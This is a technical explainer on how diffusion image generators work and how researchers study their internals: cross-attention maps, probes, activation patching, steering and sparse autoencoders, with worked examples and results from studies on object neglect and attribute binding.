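# Internal features and circuits of diffusion image generators

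## How text-to-image diffusion models work and how their insides are studied

A diffusion image generator is a machine-learning system that makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps. Most take a text prompt, which steers them toward images that fit the words. Well-known examples include Stable Diffusion, SDXL, PixArt and FLUX.1. Developers choose the network's layout and training objective, but training determines what the billions of numbers inside it represent. Interpretability researchers study the trained models to try to find out which components carry the word "cat" to a region of the picture, which internal directions represent a painting style, and what happens when a model reproduces a photograph from its training set.

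### Adding noise and removing it

The modern form of the method dates from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. Training begins by spoiling images. If $x_0$ is a training image and $\epsilon$ an array of Gaussian random numbers of the same shape, the noisy image at level $t$ is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon .$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ follows a fixed schedule from almost 1 (a clean image) to almost 0 (pure noise). Ho and colleagues used 1,000 levels and increased the noise variance added at each level, $\beta_t$, linearly from 0.0001 to 0.02. $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of the factors $1-\beta$ up to level $t$. With this schedule, the image has a weight of about 0.28 in the mixture at level 500, and the noise has a weight of about 0.96. At level 1,000, the image's weight is about 0.006.

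The network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives $x_t$ and $t$ and has to estimate the noise. Its loss is the squared error

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\rVert^2 ,$$

averaged over random images, levels and noise. This is a simplification. The full derivation attaches a weight to each level, and dropping the weights makes nearly clean images count for less. On a standard set of small images this improved the FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real pictures on which lower is better, from 13.51 to 3.17.

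To generate, the sampler draws $x_T$ as pure noise and repeats the update

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{x_t - k_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}} + \sigma_t z , \qquad k_t = \frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}} ,$$

where $k_t$ sets how much of the estimated noise the step removes and $z$ is a little fresh noise, absent from the last step. Each pass is one denoising step. The level $t$ counts down, so the "early" steps, the noisiest ones, have the largest $t$. Later samplers skip most levels and need some 20 to 50 steps, or fewer than five with models that developers have retrained for speed. The weights are the same at every step, which means that one attention head or one neuron can do different work at different noise levels.

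The model's estimate of the noise also gives an estimate of the finished image. Solving the first equation for the image gives $\hat{x}_0 = (x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta)/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$, and *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a textbook, describes predicting the noise and predicting the image as mathematically equivalent. Researchers use this formula to view the model's predicted image partway through generation. At the highest noise levels, the predicted image is blurry because the prediction with the smallest squared error is an average over many possible images.

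Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 use a variant called rectified flow, which mixes image and noise along a straight line:

$$z_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon , \qquad 0 \le t \le 1 .$$

The network now outputs the velocity $v = \epsilon - x_0$, the direction from image to noise, and the sampler takes short steps in the opposite direction. The velocity still gives the noise and the clean image, since $\epsilon = z_t + (1-t)v$ and $x_0 = z_t - tv$. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024), the technical report on Stable Diffusion 3, compared 61 training formulas. Plain rectified flow ranked below the older noise prediction with a linear schedule. It ranked higher only when training more often used the middle noise levels, where the velocity is hardest to predict. Papers commonly call rectified-flow models diffusion models, and *ConceptAttention*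 (2025), a study of the features in these transformers, does so for convenience.

### Latents, text encoders and guidance

Most current generators denoise a compressed version of the image, called a latent, rather than its pixels. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, the work behind Stable Diffusion, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) observed that most of the information in a digital image concerns detail that people barely notice. They therefore first trained an autoencoder, which has an encoder that compresses an image to a small grid of numbers and a decoder that turns this latent back into pixels in a single pass. The diffusion model learns and runs entirely on latents. In Stable Diffusion 1, the grid is one eighth of the image's height and width and has four numbers at each position, so a 512 × 512 image becomes a 64 × 64 × 4 latent. Stable Diffusion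 3 keeps the factor of eight but stores sixteen numbers per position.

The text encoder is a language network that splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns one vector per token. Stable Diffusion 1 uses the text half of CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained to give an image and its caption similar vectors. PixArt uses T5, a text-only language model from Google. Some generators also take a single pooled vector that summarizes the whole prompt. The text encoder usually stays frozen while the image model is trained.

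Left to itself, a model conditioned on text follows its prompt loosely. The usual remedy comes from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they dropped the condition at random, so that one network learned to predict noise both with it and without it. At each sampling step the network then runs twice, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing) + s\,\bigl(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)\bigr).$$

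Here $c$ is the prompt and $\varnothing$ is an empty prompt. Most current papers use this form, including *Diff-Instruct with Diffused Reward* (2026) for SDXL. Ho and Salimans wrote it as $(1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)$, with $s = 1+w$. If one entry of the noise estimate is 0.2 with the prompt and 0.1 without it, a scale of 8 gives 0.9. Higher scales make images more typical and better-looking but less varied.

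When a model uses guidance, researchers have to specify which of the two passes an activation comes from. The guidance scale $s$ also multiplies the effect of a change made only in the prompted pass, so that effect may look large partly because of $s$.

### The denoising networks

The oldest design is the U-Net. It shrinks the latent grid in stages, processes the smallest grid in the middle, and enlarges it again. Shortcuts copy activations from each shrinking stage to the enlarging stage at the same resolution. A separate body of work studies the activations in the middle, called the bottleneck or h-space, as a possible semantic space. The network alternates between three kinds of layers. Convolutions mix neighboring positions, self-attention lets every position draw information from every other, and cross-attention lets every position draw information from the prompt. Rombach and colleagues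 added the cross-attention layers, which occur at several resolutions.

SDXL (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) is also a U-Net, but it drops the smallest level and distributes its attention blocks differently. Stable Diffusion 1 uses grids 64, 32, 16 and 8 positions wide for a 512-pixel image, while SDXL uses grids 128, 64 and 32 positions wide for a 1,024-pixel image. SDXL's 128 level has no attention blocks, and its 64 and 32 levels have stacks of two and ten. Most of the places where text can act are therefore at coarse resolution, and a cross-attention map from SDXL cannot be finer than 64 × 64.

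Diffusion transformers (DiTs) cut the latent into patches, turn each patch into a token, and pass all tokens through a stack of identical blocks without changing the grid's resolution. Each block adds its output to a running vector at each token, called the residual stream. *Lay2Story* (2025), which builds on PixArt-α, describes that model's blocks as having a self-attention layer over the image tokens followed by a cross-attention layer to the text, with small linear layers producing numbers that rescale and shift the activations. The design also works at a small scale. *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports a PixArt model trained from scratch on synthetic pictures of 128 × 128 pixels, with latents of 16 × 16 × 4 and captions of at most 20 tokens.

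Stable Diffusion 3 replaced cross-attention with joint attention, in an architecture that Esser and colleagues named MM-DiT. The model cuts the latent into patches of 2 × 2 positions, puts the text and image tokens in one sequence, and runs a single attention operation over it. It uses separate weights for text and image tokens. The text input has 154 tokens, 77 from a pair of CLIP encoders and 77 from T5. A 1,024 × 1,024-pixel image adds 4,096 tokens, for a total of 4,250.

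Joint attention updates the text vectors as well as the image vectors, and this is the main difference for interpretability. In a U-Net or in PixArt, every cross-attention layer receives the same text vectors. In an MM-DiT, the text vectors change from block to block along with the image vectors, as Kang, Han and colleagues (2025) stress in *Rare Text Semantics Were Always There in Your Diffusion Transformer*. By the middle of the network, the vector at the position of "cat" also contains information from the rest of the prompt and the partly generated image, so it no longer stands for the word alone.

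FLUX.1, from Black Forest Labs, has two kinds of blocks. Its [dev] version has 19 double-stream blocks followed by 38 single-stream blocks (*MotifFlow*, 2026). Double-stream blocks follow the MM-DiT pattern, with separate weights for text and image, while single-stream blocks process the joined sequence with one shared set of weights. *Demystifying Flux Architecture* (2025) notes that the developers have not documented why they combined the two. The prompt affects the blocks by two routes (Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov, *SHIFT*, 2026). T5 supplies the text tokens, and a pooled CLIP vector, together with the time step, adjusts the blocks' computation. If an experiment changes only the text tokens, the original prompt can therefore still affect the image through the CLIP vector.

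| Generator | Denoising network | Text input | How the text reaches the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 | U-Net, 860 million parameters | CLIP, 768 numbers per token | Cross-attention |
| SDXL | U-Net, 2.6 billion | Two CLIP models, 2,048 numbers per token, plus a pooled vector | Cross-attention |
| PixArt-α | Transformer | T5 | Cross-attention |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | MM-DiT, up to 8 billion | Two CLIP models and T5, 4,096 numbers per token, plus a pooled vector | Joint attention |
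| FLUX.1 | MM-DiT with single-stream blocks added, 12 billion | T5 tokens plus a pooled CLIP vector | Joint attention |

### Cross-attention, worked by hand

Suppose a cross-attention layer has $N$ image positions, each with a vector of $d_\epsilon$ numbers, and $M$ prompt tokens, each with $d_\tau$ numbers. Call the matrix of image vectors $\Phi$ ($N \times d_\epsilon$) and the matrix of text vectors $C$ ($M \times d_\tau$). Three learned matrices project them:

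$$Q = \Phi W_Q, \qquad K = C W_K, \qquad V = C W_V .$$

$W_Q$ has the shape $d_\epsilon \times d$, and $W_K$ and $W_V$ have the shape $d_\tau \times d$. The queries $Q$ are therefore $N \times d$, and the keys $K$ and values $V$ are $M \times d$. The layer computes

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right), \qquad \text{output} = AV .$$

$A$ has $N$ rows and $M$ columns, and the softmax makes each row sum to 1. The output has the shape $N \times d$, with one vector per image position. At the largest grid of Stable Diffusion 1, $N$ is 4,096, $M$ is 77 and $d_\tau$ is 768. A real layer runs several of these computations, called attention heads, in parallel and combines their outputs with another learned matrix.

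Take one image position, the three tokens "a", "red" and "cube", and $d = 4$. The numbers are invented. Let the query be $(2,1,0,1)$ and the keys $(0,0,1,0)$ for "a", $(1,0,1,0)$ for "red" and $(1,1,0,1)$ for "cube". Multiplying entry by entry and adding gives scores of 0, 2 and 4. Division by $\sqrt4 = 2$ leaves 0, 1 and 2. Their exponentials are 1, 2.718 and 7.389, with a sum of 11.107, and dividing each by the sum gives the weights:

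- "a": 0.090
- "red": 0.245
- "cube": 0.665

So two thirds of this position's text input comes from "cube". The attention map for "cube" shows the word's weight at every position, as colors on the image grid. It is one column of $A$, reshaped to match that grid.

A word's effect on the output also depends on its value vector. If the value vector of "red" is $(8,0,0,0)$ and that of "cube" is $(0,2,0,0)$, their contributions to the output are 1.96 and 1.33, so "red" has the larger effect despite its smaller weight. An attention map doesn't show this because it includes only $A$, not $V$.

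Joint attention applies the same formula to a single sequence of text and image tokens, so $Q$, $K$ and $V$ each have one row for every token in the sequence. A word's attention map is one block of a larger matrix, and the softmax divides each image token's attention between words and other parts of the image.

### Reading activations and changing them

Attention maps and probes both read a model's internal activity without changing it. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on activations $h$ to predict a property of the prompt or the picture, for instance as $p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Konovalova and colleagues trained one on the text activations of FLUX.1, averaged over the tokens, to distinguish prompts that contain a concept from prompts that do not. High accuracy on fresh examples shows that the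 activations contain the information in a form simple enough for the probe, but the rest of the network may not use it. A probe can also pick up something correlated with the property, such as the length of the prompts.

Causal claims require an intervention. The simplest is ablation, in which researchers remove a component or set its output to zero, then generate again from the same starting noise. If the red cube turns gray, the component was needed for the color in that setting. But a component may never output zero in normal use, so a ruined picture proves little, and some experimenters substitute the component's average output instead. An unchanged picture is also ambiguous, because other components may have compensated for the ablated one.

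Activation patching, or causal tracing, copies an activation from one run of the model into another. For example, a researcher generates "a red cube" and "a blue cube" from identical noise, then repeats the blue run with one layer's activation taken from the red run. If the cube comes out red, that activation carries enough information to set the color. The runs must share the same noise because different random seeds give drastically different pictures even for the same prompt (Hertz, Mokady and colleagues, 2022, *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*).

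Steering adds a direction $v$ to an activation $h$ during generation, $\tilde h = h + \alpha v$, or subtracts it to suppress a concept. A common way to find $v$ is to average the activations for prompts with the concept, average those for matching prompts without it, and take the difference. Konovalova and colleagues did this in FLUX.1 with 20 prompt pairs for an ordinary object and 135 for nudity. On a benchmark of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, subtracting the nudity direction reduced detections of nude body parts from 612 to 105 in FLUX.1 [schnell], a fast version that they ran for four steps.

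Konovalova and colleagues steer the output of the whole transformer block because correcting only the block's update leaves its input uncorrected. A block outputs its input plus an update, $X + R$. If a steering vector corrects the update perfectly, from $R^-$ to $R^+$, the output is $X^- + R^+$ when it should be $X^+ + R^+$, so the difference $X^+ - X^-$ is still missing.

Successful steering shows that moving activations along a direction is enough to change the image. It is weaker evidence that the model uses that direction during ordinary generation, because a large enough change can push activations outside their normal range. Comparing the effect with that of a random direction of the same length helps, as does testing whether ablating the direction removes the concept.

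Researchers who intervene on a diffusion model must choose when to intervene as well as where, because the same layers run at every denoising step and a change at an early step affects the input to all later ones. A layer may determine the image's layout in the first five steps and seem irrelevant in the last ten.

Researchers also need to measure whether the picture changed as intended. The most common measure is the CLIP score, the cosine similarity between CLIP's vector for the generated image and its vector for a text. It takes little compute but is rough. In a user study by Podell and colleagues, the two variants of SDXL together received about 85% of the votes against Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, yet neither CLIP scores nor FID reflected the improvement. The choice of text also matters. In *DreamReader*, Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) steered SDXL-Turbo, a fast version of SDXL,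 to add spectacles to "a photo of Jack Sparrow". The CLIP score compared the image with this original prompt, which doesn't mention spectacles. Intervening in the second half of the U-Net worked best, but it also lowered the score the most, from 0.32 to 0.25.

### Sparse autoencoders

Ablation and steering both require choosing a unit to change. A single neuron, one entry of an activation vector, is often a poor choice because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a network represents more features than it has neurons, which works tolerably well as long as few features occur at once. For example, two neurons can represent three features along the directions $(1, 0)$, $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and $(-0.5, -0.87)$. The first neuron changes with all three features and the second with two of them, so looking at one neuron at a time would not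 reveal the three directions.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to find such directions without labels. Given an activation $h$ with $n$ entries, its encoder computes a longer vector $f$ with $m$ entries, and its decoder rebuilds the activation:

$$f = \mathrm{TopK}\bigl(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b) + b_{\text{enc}}\bigr), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b .$$

$W_{\text{enc}}$ is an $m \times n$ matrix and $W_{\text{dec}}$ is $n \times m$. TopK enforces sparsity by keeping the $k$ largest entries and setting all others to zero. Training minimizes the squared error $\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2$. If $n = 1{,}000$, $m = 10{,}000$ and $k = 20$, the autoencoder describes each activation as a sum of 20 directions from a dictionary of 10,000. An older version uses a ReLU, which sets negative entries to zero, and adds a penalty $\lambda\sum_i |f_i|$ to the loss instead of fixing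 $k$. A transcoder has the same sparse form but learns to predict a layer's output from that layer's input.

Each column $d_i$ of the decoder is a candidate feature. Researchers usually name it by looking at the images and regions where $f_i$ is largest, which is evidence only of association. To test for a causal effect, they change $f_i$ to some value $c$ by adding $(c - f_i)\,d_i$ to the original activation $h$, which preserves the part of $h$ that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. The dictionary depends on $m$, $k$ and the random initialization, so a feature found in one training run may split or be missing in another. A circuit is a set of features or components, with the connections between them, that together produce a behavior.

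### Open weights and shared software

All of these methods need access to a model's activations, which outsiders can get only if the weights are published. Developers have released the weights of Stable Diffusion 1 and 2, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3, PixArt, and the [dev] and [schnell] versions of FLUX.1, but not those of closed systems such as OpenAI's DALL-E 3. Podell and colleagues argued in 2023 that outsiders cannot impartially assess the performance and bias of closed models. Researchers inside a company can still study its unreleased models, as Hertz and colleagues did at Google with the attention maps of Imagen.

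The divide between open and closed models remained in 2026. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, reports that large companies now share fewer details of their systems. Open releases have continued. *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which was compiled by machine and later updated, and is therefore a less reliable source, lists an open-weight version of the 32-billion-parameter FLUX.2 from November 2025. *DiTailed* (2026), a study of keeping objects consistent between images, evaluated only open-weight models. Interpretability research lags behind the releases. *SHIFT* still concerns FLUX.1, and *DreamReader* uses Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL-Turbo in its experiments. It is unknown whether the findings hold for the closed generators that many people use.

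Most groups write their own code for one model and one method, which makes results hard to compare. *DreamReader*, a toolkit by Prakash and colleagues, is meant to address this by providing one interface to the text encoder, U-Net, latents and decoder. It supports four workflows: localization by ablation and patching, steering, sparse autoencoders, and "stitching", which trains a small network to translate activations between two models or two parts of one model. It records seeds, layers and denoising steps so that others can repeat a run. The demonstrations are small. In SDXL-Turbo, an intervention trained on about 1,000 prompts with and without spectacles added them reliably for some prompts and failed for others, and the best place to intervene differed between Jack Sparrow and Simba. Support for FLUX-style transformers was left to future work.

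## Cross-attention maps in Stable Diffusion and the regions each word shapes

In a U-Net, the cross-attention map for "cat" is often brightest where the cat appears in the finished picture. Researchers have used such maps to edit images, to mark the region that corresponds to a word, and to work out why a model leaves out an object or gives it the wrong color. Some of these uses require only that the maps correlate with the picture, while others assume that the maps determine what appears in it.

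### Reusing one prompt's maps with another prompt

The first strong evidence that the maps affect an image's layout came from Hertz and colleagues, who developed the editing method Prompt-to-Prompt. They worked with Google's Imagen, which denoises pixels directly, and intervened in its first stage, which produces a 64 × 64 pixel image. In a picture of a bear and a bird, the bear's pixels gave high weight to the word "bear". The animals' outlines were already visible in maps from the early denoising steps.

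These maps do not show whether attention to a word causes the matching region to form or results from it. The query at each position comes from the partly denoised image. If a bear-like patch has begun to form for some other reason, its queries may still match the key for "bear", and the map would then be a by-product of the layout.

Prompt-to-Prompt tests this by changing the maps. It generates two images from the same starting noise, for example one from "lemon cake" and one from "pumpkin cake". At every denoising step:

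1. The network processes the first image with the first prompt, and the program stores the attention maps $M$.
2. The network processes the second image with the second prompt, which gives maps $M^*$ and value vectors $V^*$.
3. The program overwrites $M^*$ with $M$ but keeps $V^*$, so each cross-attention layer outputs $MV^*$ instead of $M^*V^*$.
4. The sampler moves both images to the next step.

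The second image shows a pumpkin cake with the shape and position of the lemon cake, and the lemons in the background have become pumpkins. In the control run, Hertz and colleagues used the same noise and the same new prompt but did not replace the maps, and the cake had a completely different geometry. The two runs differed only in whether the maps were replaced, so the replacement must account for the preserved layout.

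When Hertz and colleagues reused only the cross-attention map of the word "butterfly", the butterfly stayed the same while its surroundings changed. They also strengthened or weakened a word's effect, such as the amount of snow on a mountain, by multiplying that word's map by a number between −2 and 2.

Reusing the maps at every step can hold the layout too rigidly. When the new prompt asked for a car in place of a bicycle, doing so produced a bicycle again. Hertz and colleagues therefore reuse the maps only during the early steps, which fix the composition. They show example images but report no success rate, and they could not use the method to move an object.

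In *Localized Text-to-Image Generation For Free via Cross Attention Control*, He, Salakhutdinov and Kolter (2023) controlled where objects appeared in Stable Diffusion by multiplying a phrase's cross-attention map by a mask that is 1 inside a chosen box and 0 outside it. The word "cups", for example, could then contribute only inside its box. To measure placement, they ran an object detector on images generated for 1,095 sets of boxes. The masks improved placement in every model they tried them on, including models that other groups had trained to follow boxes. Together with Prompt-to-Prompt, this is good evidence that changing a map can change where an object appears.

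### DAAM: combining the maps for each word

A run of 30 denoising steps produces thousands of maps for each word, one for every head, layer and step. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, combined them into a single map, which they named a diffusion attentive attribution map (DAAM). Because the maps come at several resolutions, DAAM first enlarges each one to the size of the image by smooth interpolation and then adds them:

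$$D_k[x,y] = \sum_{i,j,\ell} \tilde F_{i,j,\ell,k}[x,y].$$

Here $\tilde F_{i,j,\ell,k}$ is the enlarged map of word $k$ from layer $i$, step $j$ and head $\ell$. DAAM then gets a definite region by keeping the pixels where $D_k$ is at least a fraction $\tau$ of its maximum.

To score these regions, Tang and colleagues generated 100 images with Stable Diffusion 2.0 from captions in COCO, a standard image collection, and another 100 from captions with the nouns swapped. They outlined the objects by hand and measured intersection over union, the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover together. Two 100-pixel regions that share 75 pixels score 75/125, or 60%.

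| Method | Ordinary captions | Captions with swapped nouns |
|---|---|---|
| Marking the whole image | 21.1% | 19.3% |
| STEGO, which learns segmentation without labels | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| DAAM, $\tau = 0.4$ | 60.7% | 58.3% |
| CLIPSeg, which learns from labeled regions | 71.6% | 70.9% |

DAAM finds objects fairly well without being trained to, and it works almost as well on odd combinations of nouns. But Tang and colleagues outlined only objects that were present in the pictures. DAAM sets its threshold relative to each map's maximum, so it marks a region for every word, even when the object is missing.

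Words such as "running" don't describe something with a clear outline, so Tang and colleagues asked people to rate the maps from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). They sampled 200 words from each of 14 parts of speech and removed words that raters found too abstract, which left six parts of speech with enough ratings. Maps for nouns, proper nouns, verbs and adjectives averaged close to 4 (good), and more than 90% of their ratings were at least 3 (fair). Maps for numerals and adverbs averaged closer to 3, and more than 80% of their ratings were at least fair. The raters judged only whether the highlighting suited the word, and Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the same highlighting might suit "running" and "quickly" equally well.

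Later work has questioned whether DAAM should treat all heads and steps equally. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) builds on the observation that different heads respond to different visual concepts. It combines only the heads that matter for a given concept, which it selects using head relevance vectors. These vectors are computed by comparing each head's attention to sample words for different concepts while the model generates random images.

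In *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models*, Xiao and Legrady (2026) measured how widely each word's attention spreads at each denoising step. They ran Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 60 prompts with 16 starting noises each and calculated the entropy $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of the word's attention at position $i$. An even spread over 4,096 positions gives 8.3, and a map with all its weight at one position gives 0. The maps were broad and changed quickly in the early steps, then settled. In "a red apple on a wooden table", the late map of "apple" covered the fruit, and the late map of "table" spread across the surface below. They warn against treating such maps as a complete account of the mechanism or as proof of cause, and they do not claim that the timing carries over to SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX.

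### Neglected objects and leaked colors

Given the prompt "a yellow bowl and a blue cat", the model may draw the bowl but no cat, which is called object neglect. It may also draw both but make the cat partly yellow, which is called attribute leakage, a failure of attribute binding.

The maps suggest how each failure could arise. No image position has to give "cat" a large weight, and if other tokens get most of the weight at every position, the value vector of "cat" contributes little to the picture. In leakage, the map of "yellow" is bright over the cat as well as the bowl. The map of a neglected word can also mislead. For a prompt with a cat and a frog, Stable Diffusion drew only the cat, and Chefer, Alaluf and colleagues (2023) found in *Attend-and-Excite* that the map of "frog" highlighted irrelevant regions.

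Attend-and-Excite tries to prevent neglect during generation, without retraining the model. At a given step, it averages the 16 × 16 maps over layers and heads. It drops the start-of-text token, which takes much of the weight although it stands for no word, and applies a softmax to the rest. It then blurs each map so that one isolated bright position has less effect. With $A^s$ as the resulting map of object word $s$, the loss is

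$$\mathcal L = \max_s \bigl(1 - \max_i A^s_i\bigr),$$

where $i$ runs over the image positions. If the map of "bowl" peaks at 0.7 and that of "cat" at 0.1, the two terms are 0.3 and 0.9. The loss is 0.9, and "cat" determines the correction.

The program computes how the loss would change with each number in the latent $z$, then changes the latent slightly to lower the loss, $z' = z - \alpha\nabla_z\mathcal L$. The U-Net then denoises $z'$. Chefer and colleagues do this in the first 25 of 50 steps, since later steps do not move objects. At three of these steps, they repeat the correction until the peak attention for every object word reaches a minimum, which is 0.05 at the first, 0.5 at the second and 0.8 at the third. Making many corrections at once could push the latent outside its normal range and produce incoherent images.

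Nothing in this loss refers to color. Rassin, Hirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Linguistic Binding in Diffusion Models*, added that part with a method named SynGen. A grammar parser first finds the pairs that belong together, here "yellow" with "bowl" and "blue" with "cat". For each modifier $m$ and noun $n$, the loss rewards similar maps and penalizes similarity to the unrelated words $u$ in the set $U$:

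$$\mathcal L = \sum_{(m,n)}\Bigl[d(A_m,A_n) - \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u\in U}\tfrac12\bigl(d(A_m,A_u)+d(A_u,A_n)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

The distance $d$ is the symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence, $d(A,B)=\tfrac12\sum_i (A_i-B_i)\log(A_i/B_i)$, for maps that each sum to 1.

For example, suppose a picture has only two regions, the bowl and the cat, and the map of "bowl" is $(0.9, 0.1)$, that of "cat" is $(0.1, 0.9)$ and that of "yellow" is $(0.5, 0.5)$. "Yellow" is 0.44 away from each noun. If an update moves "yellow" to $(0.8, 0.2)$, its distance from "bowl" falls to 0.04 and its distance from "cat" rises to 1.25, and both changes lower the loss. Like Attend-and-Excite, SynGen updates the latent during the first 25 of 50 steps. Rassin and colleagues found that updating it for fewer steps left many errors, while updating it for more steps blurred the images.

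Human raters have compared the two methods in separate studies. The table's first three columns of numbers come from Rassin and colleagues, who used 177 simple prompts from the Attend-and-Excite work. The last two come from *Object-Attribute Binding in Text-to-Image Generation* (Trusca, Nuyts and colleagues, 2024), which used prompts with two colored objects.

| Method | Attributes on the right object | Attributes on a wrong object | Objects missing | Both objects present in the right color | Images with leaked color |
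|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 59.1% | 68.6% | 20.6% | 20.7% | 64.9% |
| Attend-and-Excite | 81.9% | 63.8% | 1.4% | 46.8% | 65.4% |
| SynGen | 94.8% | 23.8% | 2.8% | 45.3% | 32.1% |

The first two columns can add up to more than 100% because one attribute can land on both the right object and a wrong one. Attend-and-Excite brings back missing objects, often in the right color, but hardly changes leakage, while SynGen cuts leakage by half or more. Getting an object to appear and keeping its attributes off other objects are therefore partly separate problems.

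SynGen's gains are smaller on less uniform prompts. On natural-language captions written by people, Rassin and colleagues found that it raised the share of attributes on the right object from 52.7% to 63.7%, but lowered the share of missing objects only from 36.6% to 34.4%.

The choice of measure can hide these differences. Trusca and colleagues took real photographs with two labeled objects and tested whether a score could distinguish the true description from one with the attributes swapped. The CLIP score was right 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. EPViT, an image model they had trained to recognize the attributes of named objects, was right 91% of the time. EPViT had an advantage because its training data came from the same collection as the test, although they had removed the test examples. On images generated from these descriptions, EPViT's accuracy was 59.1% for Stable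 Diffusion and 80.3% for SynGen, while the CLIP scores were 78.5 and 79.2.

### Whether cross-attention does the binding

SynGen's results are consistent with an object taking the color of whichever adjective's map covers it, but they don't isolate the maps as the cause. SynGen changes the maps indirectly, by adjusting the latent until they match, and the new latent also changes the self-attention and every later step. A latent with well-separated maps may be one in which the two objects are well separated, and that separation could explain the correct colors.

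A similar doubt applies to a correlation that Tang and colleagues found across 1,000 prompts of the form "a giraffe and a zebra". When the maps of the two nouns overlapped by at most 0.4 (again measured as intersection over union), both objects appeared in 72% to 78% of images, depending on whether the nouns belonged to the same category. When the maps overlapped by at least 0.6, both objects appeared in 10% to 36% of images. The overlap might cause the model to leave out an object. But if the model draws only one animal, both words may match it, so the overlap could also be a result of the omission.

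Trusca and colleagues changed the maps directly with a method called focused cross-attention. A first run of the model records the average map of each noun. A second run sets an adjective's attention score to $-\infty$ wherever its noun's map is weak, so the softmax gives the adjective zero weight there. If color leaked only because the adjective's own token acted on the wrong region, accurate masks should stop the leak.

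Much of the leakage remained. It fell from 73.0% to 60.6% in DeepFloyd IF, an open model built on Imagen's design, and from 64.9% to 56.8% in Stable Diffusion, even though Trusca and colleagues also changed Stable Diffusion's text encoding to separate the phrases. Imperfect masks may explain some of this, since a "cat" map that spills onto the bowl also lets "blue" affect the bowl. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that an adjective's map alone determines where its color goes. Cross-attention contributes to binding, but color can also reach an object by other routes.

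One route begins in the text encoder, before cross-attention. The encoder's own attention layers mix information between tokens, so the vector for "cat" already includes some information from "blue". Chefer and colleagues expected this to help their method, because restoring the cat would also restore some of its color. But the mixing can also do harm, because CLIP's encoder lets each token draw on all earlier ones. In "a yellow bowl and a blue cat", the vector for "cat" can include information from "yellow" too. The map for "cat" would then look correct even though its vector added the wrong color.

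A cross-attention map also leaves out the value vectors. Tang and colleagues generated an image from the prompt "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed", then froze all the cross-attention maps and replaced "rusty" with "metallic" or "wooden". The shed turned gray or wooden along with the shovel, but this change was not visible in the maps because they were identical in all three cases.

The broad maps of adjectives probably contributed to this. Across 1,000 COCO prompts, Tang and colleagues found that an adjective's map covered 78% of its noun's map, while the noun's map covered only 62% of the adjective's. They had expected the noun's map to contain the adjective's. But "shed" comes after the adjective in the prompt, so the vector for "shed" also changed, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of a broad map from that of the text encoder mixing information between words.

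### Self-attention and the layout

Self-attention provides a third route. After cross-attention adds a color at one position, self-attention can carry it to other positions without changing the word's map at that layer.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared cross-attention and self-attention in Stable Diffusion 1.5 in *Towards Understanding Cross and Self-Attention in Stable Diffusion for Text-Guided Image Editing*. They generated a source image and an edited one, as in Prompt-to-Prompt, and varied which attention maps they copied from the first to the second. When they copied the cross-attention maps in all layers, a dog did not fully turn into a rabbit and a black car did not turn coral. Both edits worked when they did not copy those maps. Copying the self-attention maps in all layers preserved the structure of the source but prevented the edit. Copying them only in layers 4 to 14 preserved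 most of the structure and allowed the edit.

They turned the last setting into an editing method, Free-Prompt-Editing, and compared it with Prompt-to-Prompt using a CLIP-based score. The score measures whether the change between the two images points in the same direction as the change between the two prompts. Free-Prompt-Editing scored 0.266 and Prompt-to-Prompt 0.245 on 756 pairs of car prompts, and they scored 0.256 and 0.240 on 1,182 pairs based on ImageNet. These gains are modest, and the score depends on CLIP, which often fails to tell which object has which attribute.

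Liu and colleagues also trained probes to predict the color or animal in a prompt from the attention maps, with ten options for each. The table gives the range of average accuracies for the five animals and five colors reported in the main text.

| Maps given to the probe | Animals | Colors |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-attention map of the animal or color word | 93–98% | 76–93% |
| Self-attention map | 36–59% | 0–19% |

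They conclude that a cross-attention map contains features of the word as well as weights, so copying the map carries over part of the old content. The map of "car" in prompts such as "an orange car" also contained some information about the color, which fits the mixing in the text encoder. Accuracy in identifying the color ranged from 16% for yellow to 80% for orange.

The probes are weaker evidence than the copying experiments. Each map depends on its word's key vector, so the maps for "red" and "green" would have different values even if the pictures were identical.

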